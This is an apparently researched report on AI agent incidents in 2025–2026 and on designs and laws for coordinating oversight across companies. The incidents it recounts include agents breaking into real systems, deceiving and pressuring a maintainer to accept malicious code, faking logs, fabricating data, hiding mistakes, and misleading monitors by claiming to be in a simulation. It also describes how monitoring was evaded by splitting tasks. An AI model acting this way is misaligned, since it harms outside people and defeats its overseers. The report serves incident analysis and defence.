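An alert from Hugging Face could have helped only later. Its public notice contained no server name, account or other indicator that OpenAI could search for. If Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's server by 17 July and mentioned it when OpenAI got in touch, the companies might have made the connection three days sooner. That would have been too late to prevent the breach, but perhaps soon enough to stop the agents taking control of part of OpenAI's research network on 19 July. Hugging Face had a reason to be careful, though, because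 a victim that shares evidence without knowing who attacked it could reveal that evidence to the attacker.

Hugging Face (2026) reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs on a code sandbox, while OpenAI held the agents' messages and reasoning. Combining these records might have made it even faster to identify the source.

California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

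### The UK institute's test, July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, over 122 runs in total. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which an agent also acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

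In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the code was malicious, and the agent used a separate account to try to discredit the student. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

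The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI learned of them on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. Before publishing its account on 4 August, AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project. Together they removed what the agent had left behind and informed the GitHub users the agent had dealt with.

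Neither the developer nor the tester was watching closely enough to stop the agent when it first went out of bounds. AISI had used its permission as a trusted tester to switch off the developers' filters against hacking. It had also allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but had no monitor designed to follow the test in real time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those by outside organisations. AISI says that it should have reconsidered internet access sooner as models became more capable.

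A shared stop rule might have ended the July incident much earlier. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to monitor each run continuously. If an agent exceeds the agreed scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Such a monitor could have acted the first time an agent approached an outsider, but it would have needed a clear definition of the scope. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people. Anthropic now also asks testers to put such limits in the agent's instructions and to confirm beforehand that the task has a solution. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

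A shared alert would have been harder to arrange. The student and the maintainer had good reason to be suspicious, but the agent was posing as ordinary contributors, so they probably couldn't have known to contact AISI. An agent that invents identities won't reliably label its own accounts, so AISI would have had to register those accounts with GitHub or mark the traffic itself.

One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Without outside help, AISI could have compared the logs from different runs as they came in, which might have exposed this activity. Joining those logs with GitHub's records would have added the public side of the exchange.

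### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for a cyber espionage campaign. In this case, the agents were following their operators' instructions. Anderson explains that Anthropic's monitoring failed because the group divided the work into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents.

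Linking the records of related tasks is the form of coordination most likely to have helped. Suppose an attacker is twice as likely as an honest customer to request each task. One such task is weak evidence of an attack, but ten independent ones would multiply the odds of an attack by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Anthropic could have linked the records of Claude's tasks without help from other companies. If the group had spread the tasks among several companies' models, each company might have seen too few to notice the attack.

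The tasks wouldn't really be independent, because a security firm testing a client's defences might request much the same set. Even a complete record could therefore leave the developer unsure whether it showed an attack or a test. The targeted organisation would know whether it had agreed to a test, so asking it might settle the matter, but the developer would first have to identify the target.

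### What later searches found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records in July. The company examined about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

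Anthropic (2026) then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The wider search is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing its own work, and monitors can share the blind spots of the agents they watch. Anthropic found a related weakness when it tested newer monitors on the earlier incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the worst case, in which Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and the monitors wrongly accepted this as true. The same monitors caught the other incidents, and Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens,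 reliably catch such behaviour.

OpenAI's searches found more episodes. On 16 September it disclosed six, the earliest from October 2025 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). In one, a model looked for other people's leaked access keys and fabricated earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. In others, models uploaded files to public websites or tried to conceal mistakes. A month later OpenAI disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

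The full number of incidents may be much larger. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, though some may turn out to be minor or false alarms. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has searched about 40,000 of its past transcripts.

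The detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many incidents the searches missed, but the known cases suggest that live monitoring performed poorly. Anthropic learned of all four of its incidents through later searches, one of them about seven months after the incident. OpenAI's monitors raised alerts before and after the Hugging Face breach, but Hugging Face was the one that detected the breach. Only AISI's monitoring led staff to discover an attack on outsiders while it was still happening, and that took up to three days.

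The totals also depend on where a company looks. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it didn't cover the relevant transcripts, so a better classifier wouldn't have found the incident either. A low count from a company that has searched little is therefore weak evidence of safety.

OpenAI now plans to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organisations will generally take longer. This could leave affected outsiders waiting for public details, although OpenAI can warn them privately. Publishing too soon could also expose a flaw before anyone fixes it.

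All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, and in each a configuration error had left internet access open. If Anthropic or the partner had detected the January incident at the time, they might have corrected the error before it affected newer models. A company that tests models for several developers is well placed to warn them about such errors. After OpenAI's evaluator Irregular discovered that a model had reached and misused a real website through a configuration error, it paused the tests and reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment.

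## Design proposals: identity, shared logs, joint monitoring and shutdown

OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the July 2026 attack to its source partly by luck, when they compared stolen credentials. Researchers have proposed designs that would make such discoveries routine. Reid and colleagues offer the fullest set. They list ways interacting agents can fail and match each with possible controls and the parties able to apply them. Independent companies have jointly adopted few of these designs, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning and comparison with similar systems elsewhere.

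Three problems arise when agents from several organisations share an environment. Each company logs its own agents, but investigators may be unable to combine the logs, as when OpenAI held the agents' messages and Hugging Face held the server records. A harmful pattern may be spread so thinly across companies that none of them can see it. And no company can test the combined system in advance, because it can't put a competitor's agent in its own laboratory.

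### Tying an agent to someone accountable

Investigators can join two companies' records only if each record shows which agent acted and for whom. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding, which means confirming a person's or company's identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. In the dental clinics' glove purchase, the marketplace could check the clinics' company registration, give their purchasing agent a signing key and record the key under the company's name. The wholesaler would then verify the signature on each order. Each running copy of an agent needs its own ID, because two copies of one program can serve different customers and behave differently. If an agent starts helper agents to split up a job, each helper's ID can identify the agent that started it.

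An intermediary could keep the clinics' name from the wholesaler and release it only if something goes wrong, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. But the intermediary would then have a list of who uses which agents. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked activity records could help attackers pick out valuable targets and plant malicious instructions on the sites those agents visit.

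An ID shows who is responsible for an agent, but it can't show that the agent will behave well or that nobody has stolen its key. Certificates could add claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use, but these are only as reliable as the certifier. TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. One study that Chan and colleagues cite found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it didn't.

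Binding also makes it harder to carry out a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. A reputation system that counts endorsements would be easy to fool there. If the system could group endorsements by owner, a fraudster would need real accomplices.

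The technical standards for agent identity are further along than the institutions. Reid and colleagues describe decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials, mature web standards that let an agent prove a claim without relying on one central authority. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard, lets a website recognise agents that declare themselves. But in August 2026 there was still no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials. Websites had a similar problem with encryption until Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Large vendors may also adopt incompatible identity systems, and no institution had clearly taken responsibility for connecting them. Self-hosted agents have no obvious issuer.

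*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent without registering every agent beforehand. An investigator plants a canary, a distinctive piece of content, where the agent will read it. The vendor whose service runs the agent then searches its records for the canary and identifies the account. In tests on real agents, simple canaries made of unusual words worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. Canaries that depend on meaning also survived paraphrasing, and filtering them out made the agent worse at its task. This method might have helped Hugging Face find out whose agents had attacked it. It needs a vendor that keeps searchable records and agrees to search them, so it would be little help against a model that the attacker runs privately.

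### Joining the logs

Reid and colleagues propose a joint audit trail in which every company keeps and signs its own part. For the glove purchase, one version could work like this:

1. The marketplace gives the purchase a reference number, and every message about it carries that number.
2. Each company logs what its own systems did and signs the entries.
3. Each company sends the others a fingerprint of its entries, a short code that will no longer match if anyone changes them.
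4. If there is a dispute, the companies hand over the entries for that purchase. An investigator checks them against the fingerprints and puts them in order.

Until a dispute arises, the other parties learn little more than that an entry exists and when its fingerprint arrived. In a dispute, the joined log would show that the payment provider placed its hold before the wholesaler cancelled the order, so the clinics had not refused to pay.

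A signature shows who vouched for an entry, and a fingerprint shows that nobody has altered it since, but the entry can still be false. The wholesaler could sign an entry saying it had shipped 1,200 boxes when it had shipped none. A matching entry from an independent courier would be better evidence, though the two could be colluding. A company can also leave out an event, and others can detect the gap only if someone else recorded it.

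Even a complete and accurate log may not identify a culprit, because harm can result from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and the clinics' frozen wages are an example. The companies could use the log to trace how the wages were frozen, but they would still need a rule for sharing the loss.

### Tracing where information came from

Taint tracing follows information through a system, whereas an audit trail records actions. Software tags each piece of data with its origin when it enters the system and keeps the tag attached through every later step. For example, the wholesaler's agent might read a forum post that contains hidden instructions and pass them on in a message about delivery. Once someone discovers that the post was malicious, each company can search for everything that came from it. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that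 found 506 attempts to plant such instructions on Moltbook in 72 hours.

Tags work well for a file or database field that software copies intact, but poorly for text that an agent has rewritten, because the agent may have drawn on anything it read earlier. A cautious system would put every earlier tag on everything the agent writes afterwards, so almost every message would soon carry the tag of some doubtful source. As a partial remedy, the agent can write a short program for handling the data instead of handling the data itself. Ordinary software then runs the program and tracks each value.

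Tags can reveal a company's sources, although random identifiers would hide their names. No company can prove that its partners preserved the tags. Reid and colleagues also recommend rephrasing messages between agents to disrupt hidden instructions, which would probably destroy any tag or simple canary inside the text. Tags therefore belong in a separate field that the rephrasing does not change.

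### Monitoring the whole population

Some patterns leave no suspicious entry in anyone's log. Reid and colleagues cite research finding that after German petrol stations adopted pricing software, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. Each station's records might have shown only ordinary price changes.

A monitor that covers all of a marketplace's agents could detect such patterns. It would collect the time, type and price of each action and look for prices that move together or many buyers switching suppliers at once. It wouldn't need the text of negotiations, but prices and volumes are sensitive too, especially if the marketplace sells its own goods. Members could send totals instead of individual transactions, but this would hide collusion within a small group.

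Matching prices don't prove collusion. If glove factories raise their prices by 10%, honest wholesalers will probably all raise theirs within days. In one of Reid and colleagues' worked examples, the marketplace automatically suspends agents whose price rises match. That seems too severe for such ambiguous evidence, and asking for the sellers' cost records would be a better first response. In open environments, there may be no marketplace between the agents to collect the data.

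### Testing the combined system

Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace require its members to bring their agents to a shared test environment. Testers can then introduce faults, such as an agent that stops answering, a late reply or a malformed message. A test with one delayed payment would have exposed the clash between the payment provider's 24-hour hold and the wholesaler's one-hour limit.

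Members would reveal how their agents negotiate, which a competitor could study. The marketplace could limit this by showing each member only the results that concern its own agent. A company with no shared environment can build imitations of the agents it expects to meet, but if it uses copies of its own agent, they may well share that agent's blind spots.

Tests can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because agents may behave differently each time. If a cascade occurs in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will miss it, and it takes about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. Those 300 runs cover only one combination of agents. If ten members each run one of three versions, there could be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. The results also go out of date when members update their agents, and an agent that detects a test may behave better than it would in use.

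### Withdrawing permission

One of Reid and colleagues' examples shows how an agent can act on a permission that has since been reduced. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During a negotiation lasting several days, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its own system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is then the marketplace's dispute process.

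The remedy is to check permission again at every important action. Before a deal closes, the two agents could also exchange a structured summary of the terms, which the company's software compares with the current limit. If the terms exceeded it, the seller would learn that the buyer can't proceed, but wouldn't have to learn the limit. A cooling-off period would give people time to intervene.

Stopping an agent may not stop its helpers, so the stop signal has to reach each of them. The Shared Signals Framework could carry that signal between companies. But if a helper runs on another company's servers, the agent's owner can't verify that the helper has stopped. The owner can only get a signed statement that it has and ask everyone to refuse the helper's credentials.

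Credentials that expire provide a backup, and in open environments they may be the main protection, because nobody can reliably tell every possible counterparty that a credential has been withdrawn. A thief could use a stolen 24-hour credential for most of a day. A five-minute credential shortens that window but needs 288 renewals a day, and if the issuer goes offline for more than five minutes, every agent that depends on it stops.

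### Circuit breakers and the crash of May 2010

Withdrawing permission stops one agent, whereas a circuit breaker can slow or stop many when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Reid and colleagues recommend limits at two levels. Each operator would cap how fast its own agents act, how much they spend and how often they use their tools. The shared environment would apply stricter limits as total activity rises. For example, a marketplace that normally receives 200 glove orders an hour might start limiting each buyer's rate when total orders reach 600 an hour, hold the largest orders for review at 1,000 and stop accepting new ones at 2,000, while letting existing orders finish.

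US stock markets had several such safeguards on 6 May 2010, when prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. One applied to a futures contract tied to the S&P 500 share index, which traded on a single exchange. According to CME Group, the exchange's owner, the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from 0.25 points to 6.5. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds to let buyers return. When trading resumed, the gap was back to 0.25 points, and the price then rose by more than 40 points. The selling might have run out anyway, but the timing suggests the pause helped.

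Individual shares traded on many exchanges with different rules. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share whose price moved too quickly, but according to Euromoney (2010), no other exchange did. Orders could therefore go to exchanges that were still running at full speed but had few buyers. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, initially believed that this mismatch had made matters worse. A preliminary report by the SEC and the US futures regulator (CFTC and SEC, 2010) listed the different trading rules among the matters to review. Separate circuit breakers covered the whole market, but none triggered that day (SEC, 2010).

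The final findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* describe another kind of pause, in which many trading firms' own systems stopped trading when prices moved sharply. So many stopped together that some shares had almost no buyers left. Carriers later cut off Orange Spain in a similar way, by rejecting its routes at the same time.

Regulators first dealt with the mismatch between exchanges. Before the crash, a halt on one exchange had not bound the others. Under trial rules introduced that year, a pause in one share applied to every US stock market and to the related options and futures, as a guide by the SEC explains. These pauses had a weakness of their own, because a single mistaken trade could trigger one. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement, again as a trial. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* and Cooley's *SEC Approves Two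 Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* describe the new system, which had these main steps:

| Measurement | Response | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|
| A trade would be more than 5% (10% for less-traded shares) from the recent price | Exchanges refuse the trade | Trading at prices inside the band continues |
| Nobody can trade inside the band for more than 15 seconds | Every market pauses that share | After five minutes |
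| The S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, or 13% | Every market stops trading shares | After 15 minutes, for most of the day |
| The S&P 500 falls 20% in a day | Every market stops trading shares | The next trading day |

The bands double in width at the start and end of the day, when prices normally move more. If a share has been trading at $40, a 5% band runs from $38 to $42. A mistaken sale at $30 fails, whereas under the earlier rules it could have stopped all trading in the share. Similarly, some routers drop one faulty route instead of closing the whole connection. A marketplace for agents could also refuse an order for 12,000 boxes from a customer that normally buys 1,200, and pause the account only if the strange orders continue.

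*“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) reports the SEC's estimate that a 7% threshold would have triggered 13 times since 1962, about once every four years. The existing market-wide breakers had triggered only once since 1988.

Price bands have not prevented every disorderly fall. On 24 August 2015, 19% of exchange-traded funds (baskets of investments that trade like shares) fell by 20% or more, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). The cause was still disputed months later, so the episode doesn't show whether the pauses helped or hurt.

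Exchanges also have a single price to measure for an identical product and a regulator that can impose rules on all of them, while marketplaces for agents have neither. Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can stop a cascade that crosses several platforms, and that no standards body has brought the operators together to arrange a joint halt. The Cooperative AI Foundation still lists circuit breakers for groups of agents among the research it wants to fund.

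Within one marketplace, software can trigger the breaker based on a clear measurement, such as the number of orders. Judgments about fraud are harder to automate, and letting any member order a halt would let members block their competitors. The marketplace could instead require evidence from two members with separate sources. Reid and colleagues would keep the thresholds on shared resources secret so that agents can't game them, although stock exchanges publish theirs. Secrecy makes it harder to stay just under a limit, but it also prevents honest operators from planning for a halt. A marketplace could publish what each stage does without revealing the exact threshold that starts it.

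How the marketplace should resume trading depends on what caused the halt. A timer suits a panic, because buyers may return once they have had time to look at prices. It doesn't fix a compromised agent, so in that case someone has to establish the cause before the restart, as OpenAI's hacking tests showed. The marketplace should also readmit agents gradually, because a thousand waiting agents placing orders in the same second could trip the breaker again. If each waits a random time of up to ten minutes, fewer than two will arrive per second on average.

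Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, which would let a service shut out agents during an incident while people continue to use it. An agent that doesn't identify itself as an agent could still use the channel for people.

### A hub, direct links or a shared protocol

Operators can run these mechanisms through a central hub, through direct links between pairs of companies, or through checks in the protocol that every agent uses. The table compares what each arrangement would probably involve.

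| | Central hub | Direct links | Checks in the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point of failure | An outage or dishonest host affects everyone | A broken link affects two companies | A flaw in the common rules or software affects everyone who uses them |
| Speed | One report can reach all members, but may wait in the hub's queue | Fast between partners, slow to reach anyone else | The check comes before the action takes effect and delays every action slightly |
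| Privacy | The hub sees what every member reports | A company chooses what each partner learns | Whoever runs a check sees the data it needs |
| Trust required | The hub must be honest and competent | Each partner must be honest | The rules must be right, and enough of those checking must be honest |

A hub is the natural place to monitor a whole population because everyone's activity is visible there. It is also the most dangerous participant to trust. In the simulated town, for example, the cheating host upheld every false report it received. Members can reduce that danger by keeping signed copies of what they sent.

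Direct links suit sensitive details, such as the credentials that OpenAI and Hugging Face compared. They become impractical in large groups because n companies need n(n − 1)/2 links to connect every pair. Ten companies need 45 links, and 100 companies need 4,950. A company will probably have no link to the victim of an attack if the two have never dealt with each other.

Protocol checks can stop a bad action before it does harm, but only if the rule depends on something software can verify, such as a signature or a spending limit. A marketplace could therefore check identities and permissions in the protocol, use a hub to monitor overall activity, and leave the details of an investigation to the companies involved. Chan and colleagues add that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, while oversight tools and ways to undo an action help an operator even if few others adopt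 them. It therefore makes sense to build the oversight tools and undo mechanisms first.

### Keeping guardrails different and loosely connected

All of these designs connect guardrails more closely, which gives mistakes more ways to spread. Suppose each refusal of a customer reaches 20 other sellers, and one in ten of them copies it automatically. Each refusal then causes two more on average, and the customer will probably lose access to nearly all sellers. If only one in 50 copies it, each refusal causes 0.4 more on average, and the whole chain averages 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 refusals. An alert that prompts a seller to look for its own evidence is therefore much safer than one that triggers a refusal directly.

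Loose connections won't help much if the guardrails all make the same mistake independently. Reid and colleagues expect companies on a shared platform to rely on the same few commercial models, often without knowing it. A platform could require members to disclose which model their monitors use, though attackers would learn from a leaked list which weaknesses to look for. Giving guardrails different thresholds and reaction times would also make them less likely to react simultaneously. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants research on ways to keep agents from acting in step.

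A good argument against diverse guardrails is that attackers can look for the weakest one. If one marketplace pauses a suspicious seller and another doesn't, the seller can move, much as orders in 2010 could move to exchanges that had not slowed down. Diverse guardrails also cost more to build and test. Operators should probably share the rules for identity, message formats and emergency halts, but decide separately what looks harmful. Their guardrails should also react to different evidence, since the trading firms' separate pauses in 2010 responded to the same falling prices.

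## Governance: agreements, laws and authority across organisations

Engineers can build an emergency halt, but they can't decide whether a marketplace may freeze another company's agent, or what that company can do if the freeze was a mistake. An agreement, a contract or a law has to settle that. The dental clinics' glove purchase went wrong partly because nobody had answered these questions beforehand:

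| Question | In the glove purchase |
|---|---|
| Who may join? | Does a small wholesaler get the same alerts as a large one? |
| What must members share? | Does the payment provider have to tell the wholesaler that the new account looks suspicious? |
| How may recipients use it? | May other sellers turn the clinics away because of the wholesaler's bad-payer mark? |
| Who may order a stop? | Can the provider freeze the clinics' whole account on its own authority? |
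| Who hears appeals? | Whom can the clinics ask to release Friday's wages? |
| Who pays for a wrongful stop? | Do the clinics bear the loss, or does the company that made the mistake? |
| Who audits the coordinator? | Who checks that the marketplace treats its members alike? |

Existing arrangements among AI companies deal mostly with the first three.

### What AI developers have agreed to share

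In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, signed the main agreement, a voluntary one to exchange safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Sharing is voluntary, and members may send only three kinds of information through the channel. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are messages that get past a model's safeguards. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, along with the attackers' methods and any indicators they leave. The third is capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, attack computer networks or act autonomously.

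The agreement also restricts how recipients use the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security only, including testing models, improving monitors, planning for incidents and fixing a company's own security gaps. If Anthropic shares a set of jailbreaks, for example, Google DeepMind may train a model to resist them but may not use them to make a more attractive product. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a member had complied, because the same training can make a model both more resistant to jailbreaks and more attractive to customers.

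It is unclear how much the exchange has achieved. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either research or an attack. Three months later, it credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. Neither publication reports how many alerts were sent, how quickly they arrived or how many were wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already reported that details of how the agreement was used were unclear.

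Keeping the jailbreaks themselves secret is reasonable, but publishing counts of them would reveal very little. The US government's exchange of threat alerts shows why counts matter. Outsiders learned that its volume collapsed in 2022, and that one partner supplied most of it in 2024, only because inspectors general published yearly totals.

Membership is the more serious limit for coordination between operators. In July 2026, OpenAI could have reported its agents' behaviour to the other five Forum members as a capability of concern, but Hugging Face, the company that most needed a warning, is not a member and could not have received one this way. The Forum plans to admit outsiders, starting with other leading AI developers, so marketplaces and payment companies would come later.

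### Do reporting duties discourage sharing?

The Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse, and OpenAI did all three in July 2026. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange of useful knowledge, as when OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in its software. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, as when OpenAI notified the EU. Incident response is urgent work to contain the damage, as when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials and cancelled them.

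The Forum warns that a badly designed reporting duty can discourage companies from sharing information with each other. If telling its peers about a problem obliges a company to report it to a regulator, its lawyers will advise it to say less. A broad definition of an incident could also make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones, and a short deadline could lead companies to submit reports that later prove wrong. The Forum therefore considers voluntary channels generally better for near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't.

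This argument about incentives is plausible, but the Forum offers no measurements to support it, and its members are the companies that would have to report. The Forum keeps its own exchange separate from these reporting duties, and its slides for NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) workshop state that it is not involved in mandatory reporting.

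GovAI draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the incidents of 2026. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, yet the public learned of the incidents from researchers, government testers, the companies that had been attacked and the AI companies' own announcements. GovAI wants developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It would require independent investigations of the most serious cases. Developers would also have to preserve specified data, make agents easier to trace, and carry out a plan to fix what went wrong. The lessons would be shared with other companies.

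The Hugging Face investigation is good evidence for the independence requirement. OpenAI chose to let outside investigators in and could set the terms. It excluded its own detection and response from the investigation and, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, limited the investigators to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. This was still far more openness than any law required, and a company with more to hide could have offered none.

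The evidence on near misses is less one-sided. A law with California's 15-day deadline for serious incidents would have given OpenAI until 12 July to report the suspicious activity that its staff confirmed on 27 June. By then, the agents were already breaking into Hugging Face. If the 15 days had run from the discovery in late May, a regulator would have known by mid-June, early enough to ask questions. Reporting can therefore help with problems that develop over weeks, but it can't replace an alert that reaches the right engineer within minutes. The Forum likewise warns against treating a duty to report as a capacity to respond.

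Lawmakers can also reduce the conflict between sharing threat information and regulation. A finding in the California Legislature's *California AB 979*, a bill on sharing information about AI threats, lists the protections that federal law gives shared cyber-threat indicators, including a ban on using them in regulatory enforcement. A similar rule for AI would let a company warn its peers without regulators using the warning against it, while the duty to report would still apply separately. GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly has much the same purpose.

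Such protection won't be enough alone. Participation in the US government's exchange fell sharply after 2020 while the federal protections were in force, so fear of regulators can't be the only reason companies hold back. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed running mandatory, voluntary and public reporting side by side, with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. That seems better than choosing one channel, since the people who notice a problem may work for neither the developer nor the regulator, like the student who recognised the malicious code in the UK institute's test.

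### Duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first law that the Hugging Face incident tested. It requires the largest developers to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

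KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why the duty did not apply. The duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which the theft of code from a company does not. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Mission Local adds that dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model can also count, but only outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which might have qualified if they had not been under evaluation.

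The gap came partly from compromise. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the incident, but it is much more doubtful that it would have prevented the attack. OpenAI could have stopped its test on 27 June and decided not to, so the shutdown requirement would have changed nothing that day. An auditor might have asked why the company's monitors weren't running on the test.

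A spokesperson for the emergency office said the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The narrow threshold may also help the office, which might well miss an important report among thousands of routine ones. But the attack on Hugging Face was not routine, and OpenAI itself has since called for a stronger SB 53.

California also receives summaries from large developers of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page says developers send these through a confidential portal, where members of the public can also report critical incidents. A summary could alert the state to a growing problem, but only if the developer has recognised the risk.

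New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the cost and computing power of their training. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) lists the act's main duties as safety protocols, testing, regular audits and reporting. The act creates an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the rules. The audit requirement goes further than SB 53, which doesn't require an outside auditor.

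The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. It defines serious incidents to include serious harm to property as well as death and injury, so a break-in at another company comes closer to qualifying than it does under California's law. That may explain why OpenAI notified the EU authorities, though it could also have done so out of caution. GovAI criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent investigation after a report, or requiring developers to routinely share the lessons with one another.

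These duties fit agents from several companies poorly, because each falls mainly on the developer of a powerful model. In the glove purchase, the clinics, the wholesaler and the payment provider all use models that someone else developed. If their guardrails froze wage payments at every clinic in the state, the developers might never hear of it, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would require the three companies to report it. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting along the whole supply chain and base the duty on what an agent can do, including its autonomy, its tools and where it runs.

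Openly available models widen the gap. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used such models to power a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. This worm changed its tactics as it spread. The developer of an open model can't observe a worm running on strangers' computers, so only the victims could report it.

The lack of a common definition of "incident" is a further obstacle. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harmful events and near misses as incidents, but found no consensus on the term as of July 2025. More than a year later, Matias and Zhang still found no standards for reporting AI incidents. Without such standards, incident counts from different companies can't be compared, and an alert marked "serious" may mean different things to its sender and its recipient.

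### Legal risks of sharing an alert

A company that wants to warn its competitors has to consider competition law, because regulators scrutinise competitors that exchange information or act together. The Forum says it built its legal arrangements partly to comply with antitrust rules. Public statements can carry a risk too. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

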